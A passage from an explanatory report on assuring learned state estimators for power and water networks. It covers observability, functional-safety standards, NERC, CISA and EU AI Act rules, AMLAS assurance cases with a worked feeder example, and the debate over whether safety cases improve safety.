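Sensor redundancy largely determines how much an estimator must rely on historical data. When several sensors measure the same quantity, a plain average is enough, and a learned model is justified only if it improves on that average. The L-Town water network is more like a sparsely metered distribution feeder, where any complete state estimate depends on assumptions about customer demand.

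The time available for checking matters more for the fallback. A water utility can send a crew to check a doubtful estimate, and lose only some water and a few hundred euros if the estimate was right. A power transmission operator may have only 30 minutes to check. Engineers have months to find a drifted nuclear transmitter, but no time once an accident has begun, so they have to check beforehand.

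The three also differ in how easily anyone can check the true state. A technician can connect a transmitter to a known pressure, which is why Sizewell B could count its missed faults. A water crew can dig up the pipe, although a utility that digs only where the software reports a leak will never count the leaks the software missed. Grid operators cannot observe the whole state however much they spend, but they can put a temporary meter on a line like B and run the estimator beside it for a season before anyone relies on the estimator's output.

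## What standards and regulators require

Whether a utility has to run such a trial depends on where it operates and what it uses the estimator for. Regulators and standards bodies wrote most of the relevant rules for other things, such as emergency shutdown systems, control-room procedures or AI products in general. Some are law and others are only advice.

### How often it may fail

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical or programmable equipment working correctly. It is voluntary, although a regulator or a contract can make it compulsory. Engineers using it define a safety function, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds 800 amperes, and decide how much it must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines which of four safety integrity levels the function must meet.

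| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose an estimator is used to flag overloads and misses 2% of them. On a grid with one overload a year, that miss rate falls within level 1. On a grid with ten overloads a year, the right-hand column applies, and the same software misses 0.2 overloads a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is too many for any level. If vehicle chargers then appear on an unmetered line, the estimator may miss every overload there, even though nothing in the software has broken.

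The limits are far stricter when the estimate feeds an automatic controller. At 30 estimates a second, an estimator produces 108,000 an hour. If every dangerously wrong estimate counts as a failure, level 1 allows at most one in about 11 billion. Testing alone would take decades to support even the level 1 hourly rate.

These numbers suit hardware that wears out. Relay contacts fail at random, and a manufacturer can count the failures among thousands of identical units. Software fails every time the same conditions recur, so IEC 61508 handles it through development methods, which are stricter at higher levels. Developers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that implements it, then review and test that code. But nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. The standard's 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its software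 techniques and marks it as not recommended at levels 2 to 4.

Most control-room estimators fall outside the standard because nobody claims that they perform a safety function. Protective relays disconnect an overloaded or faulty line without using the estimator's output. The standard becomes relevant if a utility relies on the estimator to reduce a risk, for example by cutting off load automatically when an estimated flow is too high.

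ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is the main attempt to fill the gap. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The Simplex design, with its simple safe controller, belongs to the second category.

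TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but known methods can meet the remaining requirements. For Class III, no such methods exist yet. A developer could argue that a small network with verified bounds belongs in Class II when the live meters determine the state. This is much harder to argue for a network that estimates the state of an unobservable region from historical data, since no development method supplies the missing measurement.

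A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow the report. The requirements will be in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which became a registered project in May 2024. BSI, the British national standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance in its *New Work Item Proposal* and says the series will include material specific to machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application, and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026. Until the requirements part is published, an engineer who wants to use a learned estimator in a safety function has to negotiate the criteria with an assessor.

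### Whether the analysis is good enough to act on

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces mandatory standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its standard TOP-010-1(i) applies to transmission operators, and IRO-018-1(i) places matching duties on reliability coordinators such as MISO. Both concern real-time assessments, in which an operator evaluates present conditions and the effects of a potential failure. Other NERC standards require these assessments at least every 30 minutes.

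Under requirement R3 of TOP-010-1(i), each operator must have a procedure with criteria for judging the quality of this analysis, a way of indicating that quality, and actions to take when it is poor. The requirement leaves the criteria to the operator and does not mention any algorithm, so the operator has the same duty whether the estimates come from weighted least squares (WLS) or a neural network.

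NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) gives examples of suitable criteria. It is guidance and cannot change the requirement, but NERC's compliance staff give deference to operators who follow its examples. It assumes that state estimators typically use weighted least squares. Several of its checks work differently, or not at all, for a neural network that maps readings directly to a state.

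| Check for a state estimator | With WLS | With direct regression |
|---|---|---|
| Number of iterations, failure to converge | Can reveal a wrong network map | Never raises an alarm, since there is no solver |
| Time since the last solution | Reveals stopped software | Reveals stopped software |
| Bus mismatch and residuals | Available from the solution | Available only if engineers keep the physical model |
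| Abnormal voltages | Can reveal a bad solution | Weaker, because training favours familiar values |
| Number of electrical islands | Comes from the network map | Needs a separate calculation |
| Quality and age of the input data | Works | Works |

Some of these checks would have helped in 2003. For example, a timer on the last solution would have revealed that MISO's analyst had left the estimator's trigger off over lunch. But the estimate for the two-line substation passes every check in the table while the chargers are running, because it fits the meter, balances the power and arrives on time. A transmission operator could comply with R3 while its estimator wrongly showed line B at half its rating.

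The same freedom lets an operator strengthen its criteria by adding the rank test, or the standard deviation that the live meters alone give each important flow. R3 requires the operator to implement its own procedure, so an auditor could then ask for evidence that the test was running and that somebody acted on the result.

NERC also expects quality criteria for secondary tools, including offline ones, and for results that an outside company supplies. This covers the fallback as well as the learned estimator, and the operator still has this duty if a vendor refuses to explain its model. Under R3, however, operators may send the quality indication to support engineers instead of the people operating the grid. That is reasonable for a WLS solver that visibly stops, but riskier for an estimator that keeps displaying plausible numbers.

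NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but white papers add no requirements. Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, an article from a company that sells NERC compliance services, also describes NERC's comments to the US Department of Energy. NERC said that AI can support grid operations, planning, regulation and security, and committed to monitoring the risks. Schlottmann's examples of these risks are growing electricity demand and cybersecurity, and don't include incorrect estimates.

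### When people must be able to take over

The fullest advice on AI in control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The advice is voluntary and explicitly covers machine learning. The agencies note that operators may also apply it to traditional statistical models, which would include WLS.

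The agencies advise operators to first ask whether an established technology would meet the need. For line B, a meter on the incoming supply would be enough. If the operator still chooses AI, the agencies recommend limiting its active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them. If an estimator only advises, its recommendations can go through the operator's existing procedures for approving changes. Where AI does update control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person has to intervene.

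Operators should also set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. This is hard for a state estimator because nobody can measure its accuracy live. Its error on line B can reach 55 units without affecting any performance figure on the screen. The threshold therefore has to be based on something the control room can calculate, such as the number of working meters. However, a loss of meters that triggers the switch may also stop WLS, the obvious non-AI system, from working.

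Several other recommendations bear directly on estimators:

- Staff should learn to check AI outputs against other sources, such as voltage readings, temperature sensors or their own senses, and know what to do if an output is invalid.
- Operators should understand the states in which the AI can fail, and compare its false alarms with how often real problems occur. A safety layer with 48 false alarms for every real one would do badly on that comparison.
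- Safety and incident procedures should include the new ways in which the AI can fail, and how to bypass or replace it.
- Contracts should require vendors to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice, and should let the operator switch AI features off.

The agencies are more cautious about large language models, which can fabricate plausible but false information, and say these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for industrial equipment. They describe predictive models, which include learned estimators, as typical of the operational levels of a plant. The distinction is sensible because a fixed estimator, unlike a language model, always gives the same answer for the same input. However, a learned estimator can also produce a plausible but false estimate for an unmetered line.

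The agencies advise operators to keep refining models with new data and to validate them in simulation before deployment, but the two can conflict. Elsherif and colleagues retrain their estimator in under a minute after each switching operation, which would leave little time for validation. A utility could validate the retrained weights for each of the 84 layouts in advance and store them.

CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office computing rather than industrial control, and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. They highlight three technical documents from the European standards body ETSI, which cover cybersecurity and the data supply chain. They also refer operators to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary and applies to AI in any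 sector.

### Whether it counts as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Of the AI systems it permits, it sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk, which Annex III lists by use. The list includes AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the European Union's definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the amended text, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Under the preamble, a system has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property.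 A system intended solely for user assistance, automation, efficiency or better performance does not have one.

A vendor might therefore describe its estimator as an efficiency tool, but the second half of the definition could still cover it, because a wrong estimate can hide an overload. It is uncertain how broadly that half applies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.

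The draft guidelines define the infrastructure category narrowly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm. The company or body that uses it must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The category does not cover an estimator used by a small utility without that designation.

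The draft contains no example of a state estimator. The table compares four uses with its nearest examples.

| Use of the estimator | Nearest example in the draft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Raises alarms about overloaded lines | Detecting anomalies to monitor load distribution and grid stability: high-risk | High-risk |
| Estimates pressure at an unmetered junction to warn of bursts | AI as a pressure sensor in water monitoring: high-risk | High-risk |
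| Predicts missing loads for a WLS solver | Forecasting demand where safety functions are separate: not high-risk | Depends on whether the alarms rely on it |
| Helps to reduce power losses | Optimising performance or cost: not high-risk | Not high-risk |

The third row is the hardest to classify. When a supply meter is working, WLS hardly uses the predicted load on line B. If that meter fails, the displayed flow is the prediction, and the safety function is no longer separate. The provider has to classify the system by its intended purpose, which does not change from one scan to the next, so the cautious choice is to classify it by the worst case.

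A high-risk estimator brings duties for its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A utility that builds its own estimator for its own control room is the provider as well as the user. Under the Act, a provider has to:

1. Manage foreseeable risks throughout the system's life.
2. Use training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the setting in which the system will work.
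3. Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and state that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions.
4. Describe in the instructions any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.
5. Make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for which backup or fail-safe plans are one route.
6. Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it automatically, override it and stop it.

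The Act does not set a required error rate or metric. A provider could state a mean voltage error and leave out missed overloads, although that would be hard to defend as appropriate for an alarm. The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy is more useful. A provider could meet it well by listing the flows that the live meters do not determine, and the further flows that become undetermined when a given meter fails.

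For estimators that keep learning in service, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The transfers from line A to line B formed a similar feedback loop, because each estimate prompted a switch that made the next estimate worse. However, the duty does not apply to that example because the estimator had fixed weights.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before they were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date for the systems in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, as December 2, 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as some machinery, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028.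 The European Union says it delayed the duties partly because the technical standards that providers need to comply were late.

Estimators in use before December 2, 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald explain, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030. This gives a private grid company some reason to install an estimator early and leave its design alone. Retraining an unchanged network on last month's data looks like maintenance, while adding a learned layer to a WLS solver looks like a change of design. Many cases will fall between these, and a utility would do well to record its reasoning for each.

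### How much harm a failure could do

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which has no legal force. The regulators recommend starting from established nuclear safety engineering, and they consider both the consequences of a failure and how much the AI does without human involvement. An estimator that suggests which transmitter to recalibrate would rank low on both, and one that feeds a reactor's shutdown system would rank very high.

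Each country still decides on actual uses under its own rules. In the UK, a plant's operator has to justify AI in its safety case, as it would any other equipment. A review commissioned by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and published in 2024 looked at where the NRC's existing regulations and guidance might not fit AI. US plants may make some changes without asking the NRC first, but they need a licence amendment to extend a calibration interval written into the licence. This is why plants could use kernel-based software as a diagnostic aid for years, while the method approved for calibration monitoring was a plain average.

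The conditions on that approval, especially the backstop calibrations, are stricter about physical evidence than any of the AI rules above, even though the method does not use machine learning.

### Where the rules mention physics and observability

| Rule | Legal force in December 2026 | Physical validity of the estimate | Whether the sensors determine the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it | No specific check | No specific check |
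| TOP-010-1(i), R3 | Mandatory for transmission operators | Operator sets the criteria | Operator sets the criteria |
| NERC's 2019 guidance | Endorsed examples, not binding | Yes: bus mismatch, residuals, abnormal voltages | Not among the state-estimator checks |
| CISA joint guidance | Voluntary | Partly: other sensors and safe operating bounds | Only as general advice to know when AI can fail |
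| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for infrastructure apply from December 2, 2027 | Only through general duties on accuracy and robustness | Only through the duty to describe what affects accuracy |
| NRC approval of calibration monitoring | Licence condition at plants that adopt it | Yes: manual calibration by a deadline | Partly: limits on unused parts of the range |

NERC's guidance contains the most specific physical checks for a grid estimator because it was written for state estimators in general, but those checks test only for consistency. Only the NRC's conditions require comparing the result with an independent physical measurement, and they apply to transmitters that a technician can reach.

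### Whether existing rules are enough

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle to contain. They expect AI to gradually displace workers, leaving fewer people able to intervene or reverse course. They recommend acting now, before the technology is so embedded that changing it costs too much.

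The study covers AI of every kind, so its broad claim about adoption is little evidence of how many control rooms rely on learned estimators. Its point about reversibility applies closely to them, however. A utility that runs a neural network beside WLS can stop using the neural network at any time. But once the utility stops maintaining the network map and the engineers who understand the solver retire, it loses both its fallback and its means of checking residuals and observability. CISA and its partners also warn of this loss of skills.

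The opposing view is that good rules already cover the result, whatever software produces it. Schlottmann argues a version of this for compliance work, saying that AI does not change the basic obligations of the companies that NERC regulates, only how they support and document their compliance. Under R3, for example, an operator had to judge the quality of its analysis before neural networks arrived and still does, and a rule tied to particular algorithms would soon be out of date. The European Union also concluded that its original definition risked classing too many systems as high-risk, and that compliance was more burdensome than expected.

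This argument is fairly strong for transmission operators because they already have an enforceable duty that fits a learned estimator. They mostly still need to choose criteria that would catch the estimator's particular failures. NERC could help by adding an observability check to its examples, which would not require a new standard.

The argument is weaker for distribution feeders and water networks. NERC's standards generally do not cover local distribution or water supply, the CISA guidance is voluntary, and the EU's infrastructure category excludes utilities not designated as "critical entities". These networks also have the fewest live meters per unknown, so a learned estimator has to rely most on its training data there.

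## Building an assurance case for a learned estimator

Even where no regulator requires one, an assurance case lets a utility record its reasons for acting on an estimator's output so that others can challenge them. Much of the literature uses the older term "safety case", meaning an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their wider use to disasters such as the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire.

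### The parts of a case

Suppose a utility wants to show that its software warns of overloads on one line. The case needs five things:

- **Claim:** the statement to be supported, such as "the software flags at least 99% of overloads on this line."
- **Context:** the conditions under which the claim applies, such as summer loads and the normal switching layout.
- **Evidence:** for example, a test in which the software flagged all of 300 overloads.
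- **Argument:** the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here it is that the 300 test overloads resemble the ones the line will have in service.
- **Assumption:** something the argument relies on without proving it, such as a correct record of which switches are closed.

Assurance cases sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case for an advanced AI system because it links evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Engineers often draw the claims, argument and evidence as a diagram, using the notation in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

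Hawkins also recommends separating three kinds of argument. A risk argument covers only the causes of the hazard and what controls them. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust a piece of evidence, such as the competence of the people who ran a test. An operational argument covers what staff must keep doing once the system is running. Mixing them produces long documents in which readers can't find the reasoning about risk.

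### The AMLAS method

The University of York's method for machine-learned components is called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Start from the safety requirements for the whole system and decide which of them the learned component has to meet, allowing for backups and for people who check its output.
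2. **Safety requirements.** Turn these into measurable requirements on the model. Some must cover performance, and some must cover robustness to changed conditions or failed sensors.
3. **Data.** Specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** Train candidate models, record the reasons for each choice, and select one using the internal test data.
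5. **Verification.** Check the chosen model against each requirement by testing, formal proof or both, independently of the people who built it.
6. **Deployment.** Install the model in the real system, test it in realistic scenarios, and monitor the assumptions made earlier.

At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern. The developers never see the verification data, which is meant to make the model fail. If they did, the model could learn to avoid those particular failures without avoiding others of the same kind.

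Building a safety case with Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) takes substantial documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published case for a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's AMLAS page lists example cases for that brake, a satellite that detects wildfires and a system that advises on treating sepsis, but none for a system that estimates the state of a grid.

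AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before they go into service. Most learned estimators fit this description, although the examples in AMLAS are mostly classifiers. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given, so if a utility's hazard analysis omits vehicle chargers, applying AMLAS alone may not correct the omission. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system in eight stages, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

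### An illustrative feeder

This example uses an imaginary feeder, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Three branches, each rated at 4 megawatts, leave a substation. There is a voltmeter at the substation, a power meter at the start of the North branch, and a voltmeter at the far end of the East branch. The South branch has no live meter, and nothing measures the feeder's total power. Customers' smart meters report a day late. A learned estimator fills in the missing values every five minutes.

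The hazard is that a branch overheats, or its customers receive damagingly low voltage, while the screen shows everything within limits. The utility writes this requirement:

*From June to September, in either of two listed switching layouts, the control room receives a warning within five minutes on at least 99% of the occasions when a branch carries more than 4 megawatts or the voltage at its far end falls below 0.95 per unit. There is no more than one false alarm a week.*

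It adds a robustness requirement that when a live meter fails, the display marks every value that depended on it by the next scan.

No single claim can cover all three branches, because the live meters reveal very different amounts about them.

| Loading of | Observability | Claim | Main evidence | Assumption that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North branch | Observable | The alarm meets the 99% requirement | Meter calibration, rank test on every scan, simulated overloads | No generator feeds in partway along |
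| East branch | Weakly observable | The alarm meets the requirement if it sounds at 3.3 megawatts | Voltmeter accuracy, a season with a temporary power meter | All the load is at the far end |
| South branch | Unobservable | No alarm or switching decision relies on the estimate | Software tests, control-room logs | Operators treat the estimate as a forecast |

The power meter on the North branch has a standard error of 0.02 megawatts, so an alarm set at 3.95 megawatts misses a load of 4 megawatts on about 1% of scans. The utility can also use a verified bound to show that the neural network's output stays close to the meter reading.

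The assumption matters even here. Suppose a solar plant connected near the substation delivers 1.5 megawatts, while customers further along the line draw 4.5. The substation meter reads 3.0, but the line beyond the plant carries 4.5 and is overloaded.

**The East branch.** Each megawatt at the far end lowers the voltage there by 0.01 per unit. The difference between the two voltmeters has a standard error of 0.003, so the load calculated from it has a standard error of 0.3 megawatts. To miss a load of 4 megawatts on only 1% of scans, the alarm has to sound at

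4 − 2.33 × 0.3 ≈ 3.3 megawatts

The evening peak is 2.4 megawatts, three standard errors below the alarm threshold. With two peak hours a day and independent errors, that gives about one false alarm a month. If the peak grows to 2.7 megawatts, the rate rises to nearly four a week, and the branch fails the false-alarm requirement long before it runs out of capacity.

The learned estimate looks more accurate than the calculation from the voltmeters alone, but it would make a worse alarm. Suppose past data predict the load to within 0.15 megawatts. The best combination of that prediction and the voltmeter readings then has an error of 0.13 megawatts on familiar days, and it gives the voltmeters a weight of 20%. If the load jumps from 2.4 to 4.4 megawatts, the learned estimate rises to about 2.8, and an alarm that relies on it does not sound. The voltmeter calculation gives about 4.4. The alarm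 should therefore use the voltmeter calculation, and the learned estimate can go on the display.

A new bus depot could invalidate the claim. If the depot draws 2 megawatts a quarter of the way along the branch, it lowers the voltage at the far end only as much as a half-megawatt load at the far end would. With 2.2 megawatts of existing load, the calculation would give a total of 2.7 megawatts when the branch actually carries 4.2 megawatts.

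Under the 3/n rule, a utility needs about 300 independent overloads without a miss to show that the estimator's miss rate is below 1%. A real feeder may have only a handful of overloads a year, so most of the test data has to come from a simulator, and the utility also needs evidence that the simulator resembles the feeder. To check that the tests are complete, the utility can count the combinations of conditions they should cover. Two layouts, four months, six load levels and eight patterns of working and failed meters give 384 combinations, and each needs test data or a written reason for its absence.

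The values treated as true also need checking, because errors in them corrupt both training and testing. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled disputed labels by discussion instead of a majority vote. On the feeder, a comparable labelling error would be to add up the smart meter readings on a branch and leave out the street lighting.

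### Four responses to the unobservable branch

The South branch is in the same position as line B in the two-line substation, because the learned estimator infers its load from the North branch's meter and past records. The utility can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the utility can then claim | Cost | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a power meter | The same as for the North branch | Equipment and installation | The meter fails, or a generator connects partway along |
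| Widen the operating margin | The branch is within its rating while the forecast is below 2.1 megawatts | 1.9 megawatts of capacity | More new load than the margin allows for |
| Show "unknown" | The screen gives no false reassurance | No warning of an overload | Operators assume that no alarm means no overload |
| Restrict the estimator to advice | Nobody switches load on the forecast alone | Staff must confirm it some other way | Staff get used to the forecast being right |

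The margin in the second row allows for 1.5 megawatts of new load not yet in the records, plus 0.4 for ordinary forecast error. But the South branch's normal evening peak is also 2.4 megawatts, so the forecast would exceed the limit every evening. A wider margin is therefore useless on this branch, although it works on a lightly loaded one.

Only the meter lets the utility meet the original requirement on all three branches. Until it has the meter, the utility can show "unknown" on the operators' screen, keep the forecast on a separate planning display, and rely on a fuse to disconnect a dangerous overload. The main claim then has to name the North and East branches, because claiming "the feeder" and excluding the South branch in a note about context would mislead anyone who reads only the first page.

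### When the feeder or the model changes

AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update to the model. This is a minimum, because a new depot can invalidate a claim in the assurance case even if the software has not changed.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | Before relying on the claim again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The displayed estimates and the South branch forecast | Repeat verification on the new weights, then run them beside the old ones |
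| New depot or solar plant | The assumptions about where load and generation are | Recalculate the alarm levels, or fit a temporary meter |
| Rewiring | Every claim, because the measurement equations change | Confirm the switch positions and repeat the rank test |
| Replacement meter | The stated error and the alarm level | Check the new meter's calibration and its ratio setting |

Retraining does not affect the East branch alarm, because the alarm uses no learned weights. A utility that bases more of its safety argument on meters and simple calculations has less of it to redo each time the model changes.

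This works only if the assumptions are written down. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that many safety cases leave them implicit, so engineers cannot reliably work out what a change affects. On this feeder, the person who approves the depot's connection probably works in another department and has never seen the estimator. The connection form should therefore include a question about whether the site is on a branch whose alarm depends on where the load is.

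An owner cannot freeze an assured configuration if a third party updates the model without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They discuss large language models, but a vendor that retrains estimators remotely would cause the same problem. The contract should forbid updates that the utility has not accepted.

Hawkins suggests restricting or stopping operation while engineers assess a change. The control room could stop transferring customers onto the East branch until a temporary meter has run for a few weeks.

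### Updating confidence during operation

Engineers traditionally finish the assurance argument before the system enters service and rarely change it afterwards. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) note in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that, under this approach, having to revise the argument later implies it was invalid from the start. With a dynamic case, engineers expect to revise the argument and use operating data to update it.

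Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this with numbers. They attach to a claim an indicator that software can check during operation. After r passes and s violations, the indicator has

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The claim also has values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, taken from design-time tests. After each batch of checks, the method adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty. If there were violations, it then moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator.

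For the East branch, the utility could compare each evening's peak with the next day's smart-meter total, and count a violation if the voltmeters understated the peak by more than 0.7 megawatts. Suppose 98 days have passed without a violation, so belief in the claim is 0.98. The next week has six passes and one violation, which gives the indicator a disbelief of 1/9. Adding these counts to the earlier ones would lower belief in the claim to 0.97. If the penalty then moves a ninth of that belief to disbelief, belief falls to 0.86 and takes about 89 weeks without a violation to return to 0.98.

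That reaction is sensible for a violation that should never happen, but ordinary voltmeter error alone would cause one about every 100 days. With one violation every 14 weeks, belief would fall to about 0.53 in under three years, even though the alarm was working as designed. The utility should therefore count a violation only when errors exceed what the claim allows, such as two in one month. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning. They also assume that successive batches are independent, which would be false if a voltmeter drifted.

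Their demonstration used a simulated car that detects traffic cones, and the simulator provided every cone's true position. The South branch has no such reference. If the utility chose "the estimate fits the live readings" as its indicator there, the indicator would pass on every scan, and after 1,000 scans belief would be 0.998 whatever the branch was carrying. The next-day smart-meter totals arrive later but can reveal an error.

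An older NASA paper, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any method of this kind would give trustworthy results when used by practitioners. It criticized proponents for usually offering one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. The same criticism applies to the traffic-cone demonstration. The method seems useful for deciding when to investigate, but 0.86 is not a probability that the feeder is safe.

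### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. People whose task is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and discount the rest, which is confirmation bias. Leveson concludes that nobody should certify a system on the basis of such an argument.

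*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. The South branch shows how easily this bias could enter a case. Someone writing the case could truthfully cite a small test error, zero residuals, a power balance that holds and a proof of robustness without ruling out an overload.

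Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Leveson says the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. The passages Hawkins quotes support a narrower reading. The investigator, Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool", but concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft.

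Hawkins accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem and tries to counter it by having the writers of an assurance case challenge their own argument. After each step, they list serious challenges and respond to each by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence or operational argument, or setting up monitoring. Answered challenges stay on record so that later readers can see what the writers considered. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, this process reveals a hazard missing from the original list, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

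A challenge can dispute a claim directly or dispute the link between the claim and its evidence. If a temporary meter recorded an overload on the East branch that the alarm missed, that would contradict the claim itself. If the smart-meter totals turned out to omit street lighting, the alarm might still work, but the test would no longer show that it does.

People who challenge their own assurance case may still avoid the hardest questions, so Hawkins also requires review by people who did not write it. For an estimator, these reviewers can try to find a grid state that fits every live reading but overloads a line. They would find one on the South branch within a few minutes.

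Leveson (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, argues for a prescribed process because people who must follow specified steps cannot choose which evidence to present. This is a fair point, but the benefit depends on which steps are specified. An estimator that had the South branch completely wrong would still pass a checklist of residuals, convergence and data age.

Leveson's own hazard analysis method, STPA, should do better because it looks for ways a controller's model of a process can differ from the real process, such as a wrong load estimate. The utility could run STPA first and use the results as the hazard list for its assurance case, although Leveson would still object to certifying the feeder based on the resulting argument.

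### Whether assurance cases improve safety

Nobody has shown that safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence base poor. Their judgement carries some weight because all three work at York, where much of the method comes from. The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, so the useful question is whether a safety case does more good than spending the same effort on something else.

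Accident records have not settled whether safety cases reduce accidents. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that major accidents in North Sea oil used to recur and stopped after safety cases became compulsory. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, quotes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. The North Sea comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes after Piper Alpha. Leveson's comparison is also limited, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules.

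A controlled trial on real systems would be very expensive, because two teams would have to assure the same system separately. Researchers could run one much more cheaply on an imaginary feeder. They could plant ten faults in its design, such as a misplaced depot or a wrong meter ratio, and give the design to several teams of engineers. Half the teams would write an assurance case with recorded challenges and half would follow a prescribed checklist, all with the same number of hours. Counting the faults each team found would directly test whether writing an assurance case helps engineers notice what is wrong, though it would not show how many accidents either method prevents.
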